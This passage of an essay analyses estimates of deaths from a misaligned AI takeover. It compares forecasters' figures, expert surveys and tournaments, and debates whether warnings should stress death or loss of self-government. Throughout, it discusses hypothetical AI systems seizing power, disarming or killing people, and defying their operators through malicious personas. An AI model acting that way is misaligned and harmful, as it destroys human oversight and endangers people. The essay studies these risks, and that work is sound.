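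MacAskill's 80% is the chance that some humans would survive disempowerment by AI, not the share of people who would live. The species would survive even if an AI killed 99.9% of humanity and kept 8 million people in a reserve. An AI that cared slightly about humans could also keep some of them alive much more easily than it could keep everyone now living alive. The estimate also covers more than hostile takeover, since MacAskill thinks people would feel pretty fine about most forms of disempowerment. The chance of survival could therefore be high across all forms of disempowerment but much lower after a hostile takeover.

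### All or almost none

A LessWrong user argued in 2026 that the death toll from an AI takeover would probably be either very low or close to total. Four arguments support this view.

People who saw that the oceans were about to boil would resist desperately, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. For billions to die later as a side effect, the AI would have to care about people just enough to disarm them without violence, but not enough to mind killing them.

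Defences also tend to fail all at once, and the number of deaths can then jump. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses.

The third argument compares a takeover to an airliner accident. Most accidents kill nobody. Of those that kill anyone, roughly half kill everyone on board, and only a few kill around 35% or 50%. Very few combinations of speed and angle produce forces that kill about half the passengers. Similarly, there may be very few combinations of abilities and aims that would lead an AI to kill about half of humanity.

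Finally, an AI might not be rational. By one account, when today's systems defy people, they have usually slipped into a deluded or malicious persona. A future AI in that state might kill everyone even if doing so badly hurt its own interests, without calculating how many galaxies a delay would lose.

The user gave these probabilities:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
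| AI kills between 1% and 99% of people | 8% |
| AI kills less than 1% of people | 63% |

The three figures cover every way superintelligence might turn out, including good outcomes, so they are not conditional on takeover. Only the average death toll of about 89% is.

The user didn't show how the 89% follows from the table, but we can reproduce it by assuming that everything in the first two rows is a takeover and nothing in the bottom row is. The chance of takeover is then 37%. If about half of humanity dies on average in the second row, expected fatalities given a takeover are (0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / 0.37, which is 89%.

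On that assumption, a takeover that killed almost nobody would not count as a takeover. If 10 of the 63 points in the bottom row were takeovers of this kind, expected fatalities would fall to about 70%. So the 89% may reflect how the user sorted the outcomes more than how dangerous takeovers are. We also can't derive a chance of extinction from it, because the 29% includes worlds in which a few people survive.

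The airliner comparison is the weakest of the four arguments because passengers all crash together, whereas an attack on people across every continent could reach some long before others. The Khmer Rouge killed roughly a fifth to a quarter of Cambodians, and the Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans. A war that killed the same share of humanity as the Second World War would kill about 300 million people today, which also belongs in the middle row. The argument that people would fight back is better, and it counts against cases in which an AI's industry slowly kills billions of people while others look on.

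Linch, a commenter on Hutchinson's post, agreed that a death rate in the middle is unlikely, even in a very violent takeover. Linch found 35% implausible and thought that rates below 5% and above 95% were both more likely. But Greenblatt's 35% is an average. If a takeover that humanity survived had a two-in-three chance of killing 5% of people and a one-in-three chance of killing 95%, the average would be 35%. Someone can therefore accept nearly all of Greenblatt's numbers and still expect a death rate near one extreme or the other.

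### Near-certainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares don't publish a calculation like Greenblatt's. They think everyone would die, and the numbers attached to that view come mostly from interviews. In *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times profile, Yudkowsky gave the reporter a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI when they first met. He had sounded just as sure in 2022. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recalls his post of 1 April 2022, ostensibly a joke, announcing that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity" because humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem.

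The 99.5% is the overall chance that AI kills the reporter, so it already accounts for the possibility that nobody builds a dangerous system. If AI could kill the reporter only through takeover, Yudkowsky must put the chance of death given takeover at 99.5% or higher.

*Could AI end up killing us?* (2025), from New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ, reports a more modest bet that Soares made in October 2025. He thinks a child born today is more likely to die from something AI does than to finish high school. If nearly every child not killed by AI would finish, this implies a chance of just over 50% that AI kills the child within about 18 years. The bet also allows for governments stopping AI development or superintelligence taking longer to arrive, so Soares could make it while being almost certain that a takeover would kill everyone.

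Soares has been less certain about exotic forms of survival. In his 2023 exchange with Christiano, he wrote that he wasn't confidently arguing against humanity getting a small future in an alien zoo, or even its own star with luck, though he would count most routes to such a future as death.

### The estimates side by side

The table lists the main estimates with the conditions attached to them.

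| Source | Date | Condition | Threshold | Time limit | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Sept 2025 | Takeover | Everyone dead, by his definition | 300 years | 25% |
| Greenblatt | Sept 2025 | Takeover | Average share of people who die | None given | 50% |
| Christiano | 2023 | Powerful AI exists | More than half of people die, from any cause | 10 years | 20% |
| Christiano | 2023 | Powerful AI exists | More than half of people die because of takeover | 10 years | 11% |
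| Christiano | 2023 | Takeover | Billions die | None given | About 50% |
| MacAskill | May 2026 | Disempowerment | The human species continues | Past 2100 | Over 50%, perhaps 80% or more |
| LessWrong user | 2026 | None | Extinction or a tiny remnant | None given | 29% |
| LessWrong user | 2026 | Takeover | Average share of people who die | None given | 89% |
| Yudkowsky, in The New York Times | Reported Sept 2025 | None | AI kills one particular person | None given | 99.5% |
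| Soares, on RNZ | Oct 2025 | None | AI kills a child born today | Before finishing high school | More likely than finishing |

Estimates of the death toll if AI takes over range from about 50% to 89%, and Yudkowsky's view implies nearly 100%. All of them imply that a takeover would kill billions of people on average, but they differ much more on whether anyone would survive.

### What the numbers are worth

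These estimates are a few people's judgments, because there are no data on AI takeovers. MacAskill called Greenblatt's notes "probably the best thing written on expected fatalities". Greenblatt described them as "pretty low-effort" and regretted that LessWrong's moderators had featured them instead of something better. He ran out of time to discuss in detail why AIs might want to spare people, even though his result depends largely on the 85% he gave for that motivation.

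Christiano advised readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. He said he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. Greenblatt has also given different figures, putting the chance that an AI is kind enough to want people alive at roughly 50% in one comment and 35% in another.

The agreement on 50% isn't strong evidence either. Greenblatt, Christiano and MacAskill all rely on the argument that sparing people takes very little, and MacAskill refers readers to Greenblatt's notes for it. If the argument is wrong, all three are wrong. A commenter on Christiano's 2023 post arrived at very similar numbers, including a 24% chance of takeover, with many people living reasonable lives in about half of those cases, but suspected that the similarity mostly reflected how uninformative such numbers are.

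Historical comparisons still require judgement. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) used intuition to give some groups of past events less weight before averaging them, so the averages depend on those choices.

Writing the numbers down is useful because it lets other people find the step they disagree with. Because the 85% was stated, others could work out that replacing it with 10–15% raises expected fatalities from 50% to nearly 90%. A reader of Greenblatt's notes wondered whether we know too little to give a number at all. That goes too far, but the calculation can't show which input is right. Christiano warned against relying on his own figures. He wrote that only the 15% for takeover by AI systems that humans build had much to do with his job, and that he wouldn't recommend deferring even to that.

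## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

The estimates in the last section come from a handful of people, several of whom had read each other's work. Surveys collect the views of hundreds or thousands of researchers, many of whom have never written about the subject. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Journalists often report its results as the chance that AI kills everyone, but the questions covered more than extinction.

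### What AI Impacts asked

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a survey of people who had published in one of six leading AI venues. The 2,778 people who responded in October 2023 were about 15% of those contacted, according to Grace's *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

Each respondent got one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause or the time limit.

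| Cause and time limit | People who answered | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The researchers also asked all respondents to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%.

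We can't tell from any of these answers how many people would die. Two researchers could both answer 10% to the first question even if one thinks there is a 9% chance of extinction and a 1% chance that people survive without power, and the other thinks the reverse. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* has the same problem, because its "extinction doctrine" covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment.

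Because of the word "similarly", a researcher who expects an AI to keep people comfortable but powerless might leave that outcome out as less severe than extinction. So the answers don't measure the chance of takeover either. The first question also covers humans using AI to kill everyone, which needn't involve a takeover.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes many headlines reporting a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Those headlines left out the second half of the survey question, so many readers never saw it.

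The survey came closest to separating the outcomes when respondents rated how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved. In one, a powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe. In another, powerful AIs with bad goals give people less say in decisions. More respondents rated the catastrophe as deserving extreme concern. But as Grace and colleagues point out, a scenario can be concerning because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and the ratings don't show which.

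### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the researchers emailed 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses (about 10%). They analysed 1,580 of these after removing people they had invited by mistake.

The median answer to the general question about extinction or similar disempowerment doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with about 47% in 2023. Many people answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few more people choose 10%.

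About a quarter of respondents (26%) put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 25% or more, which is high for a group that mostly doesn't specialise in AI risk. Because the question still combines the two outcomes, the newer survey is no better than the older one as evidence about deaths. Similar shares of respondents (46% and 43%) called the two kinds of scenario involving AIs with the wrong goals a substantial or extreme concern.

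### The persuasion tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants forecast mass death and extinction separately. The participants included superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests, and experts on AI or other existential risks. They first made forecasts individually, then debated them in teams and could revise them.

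These were the median forecasts for events before 2100:

| Group | AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | Extinction caused by AI | Second figure divided by the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Superforecasters | About 2% | About 0.4% | About 20% |

The two medians may come from different people, so the typical expert did not necessarily think that a catastrophe of this size had a one-in-four chance of killing everyone. Here are three invented experts whose medians are also 12% and 3%.

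| | Catastrophe | Extinction | Chance that a catastrophe kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 4% | 3% | 75% |
| Elif | 12% | 0.6% | 5% |
| Femi | 30% | 24% | 80% |

Dividing one median by the other gives 25%, but none of the three experts believes anything close to that. Two of them think a catastrophe would usually kill everyone, and Elif thinks it almost never would. To find what a typical expert thinks, you have to calculate each person's ratio and then take the median, which here is 75%.

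The groups were also small. Grace and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts' median on extinction. Even if the 12% were exactly right, dividing that interval by it would give a range of 4% to 83%.

Even a separate ratio for each forecaster wouldn't give the chance of extinction after a takeover. The catastrophe could be a terrorist attack that used AI but left humans in control of the world. And a takeover that killed 5% of people, about 400 million, wouldn't count as a catastrophe. The tournament does show that many forecasters saw an important difference between mass death and extinction, which the AI Impacts questions couldn't record.

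### What the institute has found since

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public several times a year. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it asked the panel between May and June 2026 about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of people within five years. It asked for separate forecasts for a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid scenario, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then.

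| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A catastrophe would count here whether it killed one person in eight or everyone, so the numbers measure how likely experts think mass death is, but not how many people they think would die.

The institute handled ratios correctly on another question. It calculated the share of all catastrophic risk that comes from AI in each expert's forecasts, then took the median, which was 67% if progress is rapid. Dividing the median forecast for AI (10%) by the median for all causes (15%) gives the same answer in this case, but the individual forecasts are needed to check whether that shortcut works.

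The institute has also found that experts tend to underestimate AI progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert thought it would take until 2030 for AI to reliably complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the median superforecaster said 2028. In 2022 the superforecasters had been much less worried about extinction than the AI experts, but they evidently don't always expect slower progress.

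If experts underestimate progress, they probably also underestimate the chance of catastrophe. Someone who agrees with both columns of the table, thinks only those two worlds are possible, and gives the rapid world a 20% chance should put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 3.6%. If they raise the chance of the rapid world to 60%, the risk becomes 6.8%. We can't infer from this whether they should also expect more people to die if a catastrophe happens. Earlier sections gave reasons to think that stronger AIs might kill fewer people while taking power and more afterwards.

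### Different catastrophes under one number

In other surveys, "catastrophe" includes much smaller events. Researchers at MIT and elsewhere asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, and the experts judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so an event could qualify without killing anyone. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that can improve itself. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 30% found it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. That figure is the share of researchers who held this view, so it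 can't be compared with an individual's estimate of the probability.

Published p(doom) figures are even harder to compare, because each person decides what counts as doom. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* cites 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, and 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Hinton's figure is for human extinction, while Amodei's is for things going "really, really badly", so Amodei's higher figure doesn't show that he thinks extinction is more likely. If he thinks two in five of those bad outcomes would kill everyone, his estimate for extinction is 10%, at the bottom of Hinton's range. If he thinks one in 25 would, it is 1%.

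The table gives some other well-known figures.

| Person | Figure | Event | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, September 2026 | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None given |
| Geoffrey Irving, October 2026 | About 50% | Everyone dies | None given |
| Marcus Williams, September 2026 | 70% | Human extinction | Three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown |

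Hinton was speaking to the BBC, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the figure from Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists. Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave his figure in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). The figure for Williams, who works at OpenAI, comes secondhand from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

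Williams's condition greatly affects his estimate. If he thought there was a 50% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would remove the danger for those three years, his overall estimate of the chance of extinction would be 35%. Averaging the four figures would be meaningless because they cover different kinds of events over different periods.

None of these people gives separate figures for takeover and for extinction after a takeover, not even Hinton and Irving, who do mean extinction.

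### Who answers

People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer surveys about it. The clearest example is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed people who chose to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, their median answer was about 50% on a question adapted from AI Impacts' general one, which had a median of 5% among AI researchers. Slightly different wording and more than two years of AI progress may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

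The MIT experts were also an unusual group. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 269 of the 272 had at least two years of experience working on AI risk. Of the 227 whose employers are listed, only nine worked at a frontier AI company. Interviews with AI company staff cover people the MIT group mostly lacked, but those interviewed were not a representative sample either. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series by the nonprofit Palisade Research in which Irving and others gave high chances of extinction. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, and that those who agreed mostly had something to say.

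AI Impacts did more to avoid this. Grace says the 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit out of annoyance at the extinction questions. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was still 5%.

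Grace's last point is a good answer to the charge that activists produced the 5%, but it also shows that people who had barely considered the question gave the same typical answer as everyone else. Someone who has never thought about why an AI might spare people probably has no settled view on how many would die, and may have chosen 5% just as a convenient way of saying "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

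About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023, and 90% in 2024, didn't respond, and their views could differ from the respondents' in either direction. Portfolio notes that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts looked for respondents. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

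### How much the wording matters

Small changes in the wording of a survey question can produce large differences in the answers. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation*, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

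The questions about extinction show a smaller inconsistency. The median probability was higher for disasters caused by people's inability to control AI than for disasters caused by AI advances in general, even though the second group includes the first. Different people answered the two versions, and the shares giving at least 10% were close (51% and 47%), so the gap may be partly due to chance and to people answering in round numbers.

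When O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers using an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. This result gives a very different impression from the AI Impacts findings but doesn't contradict them, because a researcher can think there is a 10% chance of disaster this century and still worry more about a nearer-term problem such as deepfakes.

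Researchers can also misreport their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panelists would later say that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average expert said 23%. Its report presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. These are different quantities, because if 23% of panelists were sure to say that progress was rapid, the chance that most of them would say so would be zero. The institute corrected the report after a critic noticed the error, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, its post about the panel.

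### No record to check against

We can test a weather forecaster by counting how often it rained on the days they gave a 30% chance of rain. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way, because it has never happened and no one would be left to compare the forecasts if it did. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within months or a few years, and it isn't clear how much of their skill carries over to an event with no precedent.

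Forecasts of AI progress can be checked, and experts have done badly on some of them. Those errors are a reason to doubt their estimates of when dangerous AI will arrive, but they don't show whether experts are too optimistic or too pessimistic about what such an AI would do to people. Grace calls the AI Impacts answers rough estimates. Axios reports that Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

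The surveys are still good evidence that many AI researchers, including researchers with no professional interest in the subject, don't dismiss the chance of a disaster on the scale of extinction. They provide almost no evidence about what share of humanity would die in a takeover.

### The question nobody has asked

None of these surveys asks how many people would die if AIs took over. Here is a question that would:

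> Suppose that, before 2100, misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power in the world, without human consent and with no human group controlling them. Of the people alive when the AIs begin to seize power, what share will have died because of the AIs' actions by ten years after the takeover? Include deaths the AIs didn't intend, such as those from famine. Give a probability for each range, making the total 100%.

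One person might answer like this:

| Share of people who die | Probability |
|---|---|
| Less than 1% | 40% |
| 1% to 10% | 10% |
| 10% to 50% | 10% |
| 50% to 90% | 10% |
| More than 90%, but not everyone | 5% |
| Everyone | 25% |

This answer gives a 25% chance of extinction within ten years and a 40% chance that more than half of humanity dies. Expected fatalities, calculated from the midpoint of each range, are also about 40%. The answer could therefore be compared with both Greenblatt's average and Christiano's chance that most people die, as long as the survey also accounted for their different definitions and time limits.

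As a second question, researchers should ask whether any humans would be alive 300 years after the takeover, the time limit Greenblatt uses. They should also ask whether respondents count people as dead if an AI has scanned their brains without consent, since that could shift an answer from the bottom row to the top one.

Respondents should give their chance of a takeover separately. Otherwise, someone who thinks a takeover is almost impossible might put 100% in the top row to mean that it won't happen.

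## Arguments for stressing death and for stressing lost self-government

People who want to warn the public about AI takeover have to decide now, without a better survey, whether to talk first about death or about humans losing the power to govern themselves. Writers on communication call this choice of emphasis framing. People who agree that takeover is a serious danger still disagree about how to frame it, partly because they expect different numbers of deaths and partly because they have different ideas about what honesty requires.

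### The case for stressing death

Most of the argument for stressing death comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2024, it published a communications strategy for persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development. MIRI's communications manager wrote that policymakers would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned smarter-than-human systems "will kill everyone, including their children".

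MIRI's strategy gives several reasons for this bluntness. Other organisations already offer a watered-down message, though many of their staff privately agree with MIRI. Audiences are numb to ordinary political talk and notice when someone is manipulating them. MIRI also thinks only the full message could motivate governments to take measures as drastic as the ones it wants.

Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, answers people who advise campaigners to talk about lost jobs, AI-assisted bioterrorism or the water that data centres use instead. He sees four problems with this advice:

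1. It's dishonest, and people can tell. When a speaker argues about an issue they consider secondary, the argument tends to look slightly off, and listeners conclude that the speaker is confused or hiding something.
2. It's probably unnecessary, because officials respond better to frank talk about superintelligence than to talk about deepfakes.
3. It leads to the wrong remedies. Measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism would do little to stop the race to superintelligence.
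4. There may not be time to start with familiar dangers and work up to superintelligence over many years.

Soares's arguments are all against changing the subject. Warning that humans could permanently lose control of superintelligence doesn't change the subject, so most of what he says doesn't count against that warning. His third point arguably supports it, because a listener who hears only that AI could kill everyone might picture terrorists with a biological weapon and ask for better pandemic surveillance, which wouldn't prevent a takeover.

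Soares's evidence about officials is also thin. He describes a dinner where he urged the guests to speak openly, and the boldest suggestion was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. An elected official replied that he was much more worried about self-improving AI wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. This shows that at least one official was willing to discuss extinction, but he already believed in the danger, so it isn't evidence that such talk persuades anyone.

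The endorsements for Soares and Yudkowsky's book are somewhat better evidence. Soares and Yudkowsky approached seven national security professionals, and five gave strong praise. A sixth, the retired general Jack Shanahan, wrote that he doubted AI was on course to cause extinction but still wanted prudent steps against the worst outcomes. A blunt prediction can evidently win support from someone who doesn't accept it. But most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment.

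In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues that softened warnings can backfire. Friends of his helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised them to be much more explicit about extinction and to demand more. The legislature weakened the bill, and the governor vetoed it. One friend thought an even milder bill might have passed. Soares thought the mildness was the problem, because politicians saw the bill as an attempt to regulate an ordinary new industry. He reasoned that nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports, so the request looked "fishy". He concedes that the episode is consistent with either view.

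A simpler argument for talking about death is that everyone understands it. Axios points out that researchers may use a 10% chance of doom to express deep uncertainty about a new technology, while other people compare it with risks they know. If Boeing's head of safety announced a one-in-ten chance that its next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe, few people would want to fly on one. People have no equally familiar standard for judging a 10% chance of losing self-government. But being easy to understand doesn't make a message effective. In the message test in *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, existential risk was the worst-performing theme among the 1,063 participants.

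### The 2024 exchange over "kill everyone"

In the comments under MIRI's strategy, Ryan Greenblatt objected to its central claim that everyone will die. He thought that if AI took over, the chance of literally everyone dying was below 50%, though there was a substantial chance of at least a billion deaths. He wrote that reasonable people will respond to MIRI's claim by asking "but will they?", and that MIRI hadn't seriously answered the best objections. He warned that potential allies would have to distance themselves.

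Daniel Kokotajlo, one such ally, said in the same thread that his views were similar to MIRI's but less extreme. He thought it very plausible that AI would kill literally everyone, but he didn't think this was the most likely outcome. He could support much of what MIRI wanted without being able to repeat its claim that everyone would die.

Several people replied that the distinction didn't matter. They argued that if an AI kept a few people alive for some odd purpose, or kept only scans of their brains, most listeners would regard that as everyone dying, or as something worse. That's reasonable when a handful of people survive, but Greenblatt's doubts also cover takeovers in which billions of people live, which listeners wouldn't regard as everyone dying.

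The communications manager answered that the exotic scenarios wouldn't reassure audiences, and that explaining them would reduce MIRI's credibility by making it sound weird. A critic pointed out that MIRI had just rejected, in its strategy, advice to save credibility by avoiding weirdness.

MIRI's best defence was that its staff meant what they said. One employee wrote that they wouldn't be comfortable saying "AI is going to kill everyone" if they thought even a few humans were likely to stay biologically alive. Greenblatt accepted that someone who put the chance above 75% could honestly say this, but he doubted that MIRI's leaders were that confident. MIRI's *The Problem* has since put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. If MIRI's leaders believe that, they meet Greenblatt's standard for honesty.

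They haven't fully answered his point about credibility. A person can sincerely believe a claim without being able to defend it against informed critics. Soares has admitted that he doesn't think much about whether an AI might spare people, which is the question those critics would raise.

Another commenter wanted a stricter standard of honesty. A speaker can avoid false statements, leave out nothing that listeners would be surprised to find missing (the "onion test"), and still choose facts to steer people towards a decision. The commenter thought speakers should instead try to give people what they need to decide for themselves.

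This standard is awkward for MIRI too. Soares thinks people should say what really worries them, and he cares mostly about what happens to the rest of the universe, so he might be expected to lead with that. A MIRI employee acknowledged the problem during the exchange, saying that the lost potential of the universe was morally more important, but that the thought of friends and family all dying was also horrifying. The employee felt obliged to mention both in public fairly regularly. MIRI's 2024 mission statement mentions both in a single sentence, which says the institute expects loss of control to result in human extinction and the loss of the future's potential value.

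### The case for stressing loss of control

Greenblatt has also asked other writers not to fixate on "literally everyone dying", because it is unclear whether a takeover would kill everyone. He wished there were a short term for a catastrophe as bad as a billion deaths or humanity losing control of its future. People suggested "existential catastrophe", which needs explaining, and "extinction-level", which still uses the word he wanted to avoid.

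A warning that AI will take over and kill everyone is less likely to come true than a warning about takeover alone, because both things have to happen. It is also easier to attack. If a critic argues that an AI would probably keep some people alive, an audience may think the critic has refuted the whole warning, even though the critic hasn't addressed whether AI will take over.

Ordinary listeners may react the other way. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in 1983 that people often judge a detailed story more likely than one of its own parts, although it can't be. A story that ends with everyone dying could therefore make a takeover more believable to people hearing about it for the first time. That might help campaigners persuade people, but it would hardly inform them.

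Warnings about losing control can also explain how the danger arises. One commenter recommended telling American policymakers that AI could overthrow the US government, because "kills everyone" doesn't convey that an AI would seize power for itself. Describing an overthrow makes clear that the AI would take power from the government, and it suggests what to protect, such as the military's chain of command. But it understates the danger, since countries have often recovered from coups, and people elsewhere might think it was only America's problem. The commenter's other suggestion, "causes a national security emergency", could equally describe a war with China.

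Other writers think that talk of annihilation distracts from more likely harms. The lawyer and typographer Matthew Butterick, in *Domination*, argues that AI could be catastrophic without physically hurting anyone, by badly damaging politics, the economy, popular culture, or people's intellectual and emotional lives. He considers these harms much more likely than annihilation. He fears something that might turn people into domesticated animals grazing in its pasture, not something more intelligent than he is. He expects such a system to be rather stupid and go unnoticed for a long time. It would rely on people to maintain the power grid and keep them docile with "goodies", as human authoritarians do.

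Butterick is probably right about the likelihoods, because AI could damage politics or culture in many ways, most of which don't require a takeover. But a less likely harm can be much worse, so likelihood alone doesn't settle what a warning should put first. He agrees that even a small chance of an AI catastrophe could outweigh the benefits.

Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes a more suspicious version of this argument. Tobacco companies defended themselves by calling for more research, he writes, while AI companies fill public debate with possible future risks. This may be true of some companies, but it doesn't show whether the risks are real. And according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, experiments found that reading about existential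 risk didn't reduce concern about more immediate harms.

That post recommends starting with harms close to home, but it also makes a democratic argument that applies to takeover. Companies and investors are already shaping a technology that will affect everyone, without asking the public. A person who objects to that has even more reason to object to an AI that nobody could ever overrule. Someone who only fears being killed by AI doesn't have this reason to care who makes the decisions today.

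### What "loss of control" fails to convey

"Loss of control" could describe a car skidding on ice, and some official definitions would cover a coding agent that deletes a database, as the first section explained. A listener may therefore imagine a technical fault that engineers will quickly fix.

"Disempowerment" has a different problem, which is that people who already feel powerless may not see what they would be losing. One person in the debate worried that listeners would answer that capitalism has disempowered them already. Another, who talks to strangers about AI, has found that most hostility to it concerns companies, governments and employers, none of which ordinary people control. People who feel powerless might even welcome a change. A voter who thinks all politicians are corrupt could prefer an AI that takes no bribes, and AI politicians win support for much the same reason in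 Critch and Tsimerman's scenario.

Talk of lost control can also make people think about *which humans* have control. In an interview, US Vice President J.D. Vance was asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of hand. He said he didn't know, because if the US paused and China didn't, "we find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." For him, fear of losing self-government was a reason to keep racing. A warning about death is harder to take this way, because an AI that kills everyone would also kill the people who built it first.

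When Greenblatt's side suggested "AIs might violently takeover the world", MIRI's communications manager replied that this sounded like the *Terminator* films, in which humans can band together and beat the machines. MIRI wanted to convey a total loss of control, and it said that everyone will die partly to make clear that humans could not regain control.

Writers can fix much of this by being more specific. The warning "AI could take power permanently, and nobody could ever vote it out, switch it off or change its mind" doesn't sound like a technical fault, and it rules out a rebellion. But however specific the wording, a speaker who thinks a takeover would probably kill most people misleads the audience by talking only about control, just as a doctor who expects a disease to kill a patient would mislead them by saying only that they will have to give up work.

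### Whether a comfortable life under AI rule would be as bad as death

Suppose an AI takes over and treats everyone well. People have good food, excellent medicine and plenty to do, but they can never again change how the world is run. How bad this would be depends on whose interests count and on what people value.

For most people alive today, living under AI control would be much better than dying. Billions of people already live under governments they can't vote out, and few of them would rather be dead. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that most people would refuse to plug into a machine that gave them a lifetime of pleasant illusions, which suggests that they want more than comfort, but they could still prefer the machine to death.

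The comfort might not last, however. The economist Amartya Sen argued that functioning democracies don't have famines, because rulers who face voters and a free press have strong reasons to prevent them. People ruled by an AI would have no such way to put pressure on it. If there were a 0.1% chance each year that the AI stopped looking after people, they would have about a 95% chance of still being safe after 50 years but only a 37% chance after 1,000, so the danger would be much greater for their descendants than for people now living.

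Future generations make the comparison harder, because extinction would prevent them from existing. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, because only killing everyone ends human history. On this view, extinction is far worse than a comfortable life under AI rule in which people go on having children. Other philosophers think that never being born harms nobody. On their view, extinction harms the people it kills, while AI rule takes self-government from every later generation.

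Nick Bostrom, who popularized the term "existential risk", defined it in 2013 as a threat to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to destroy permanently and drastically its "potential for desirable future development". A takeover that killed nobody could meet the second part of this definition. If people kept the Sun but an AI turned every other star within reach into something worthless, humanity would lose almost everything it might have had. For someone who cares mainly about that potential, this outcome would be almost as bad as extinction, even if people lived comfortably.

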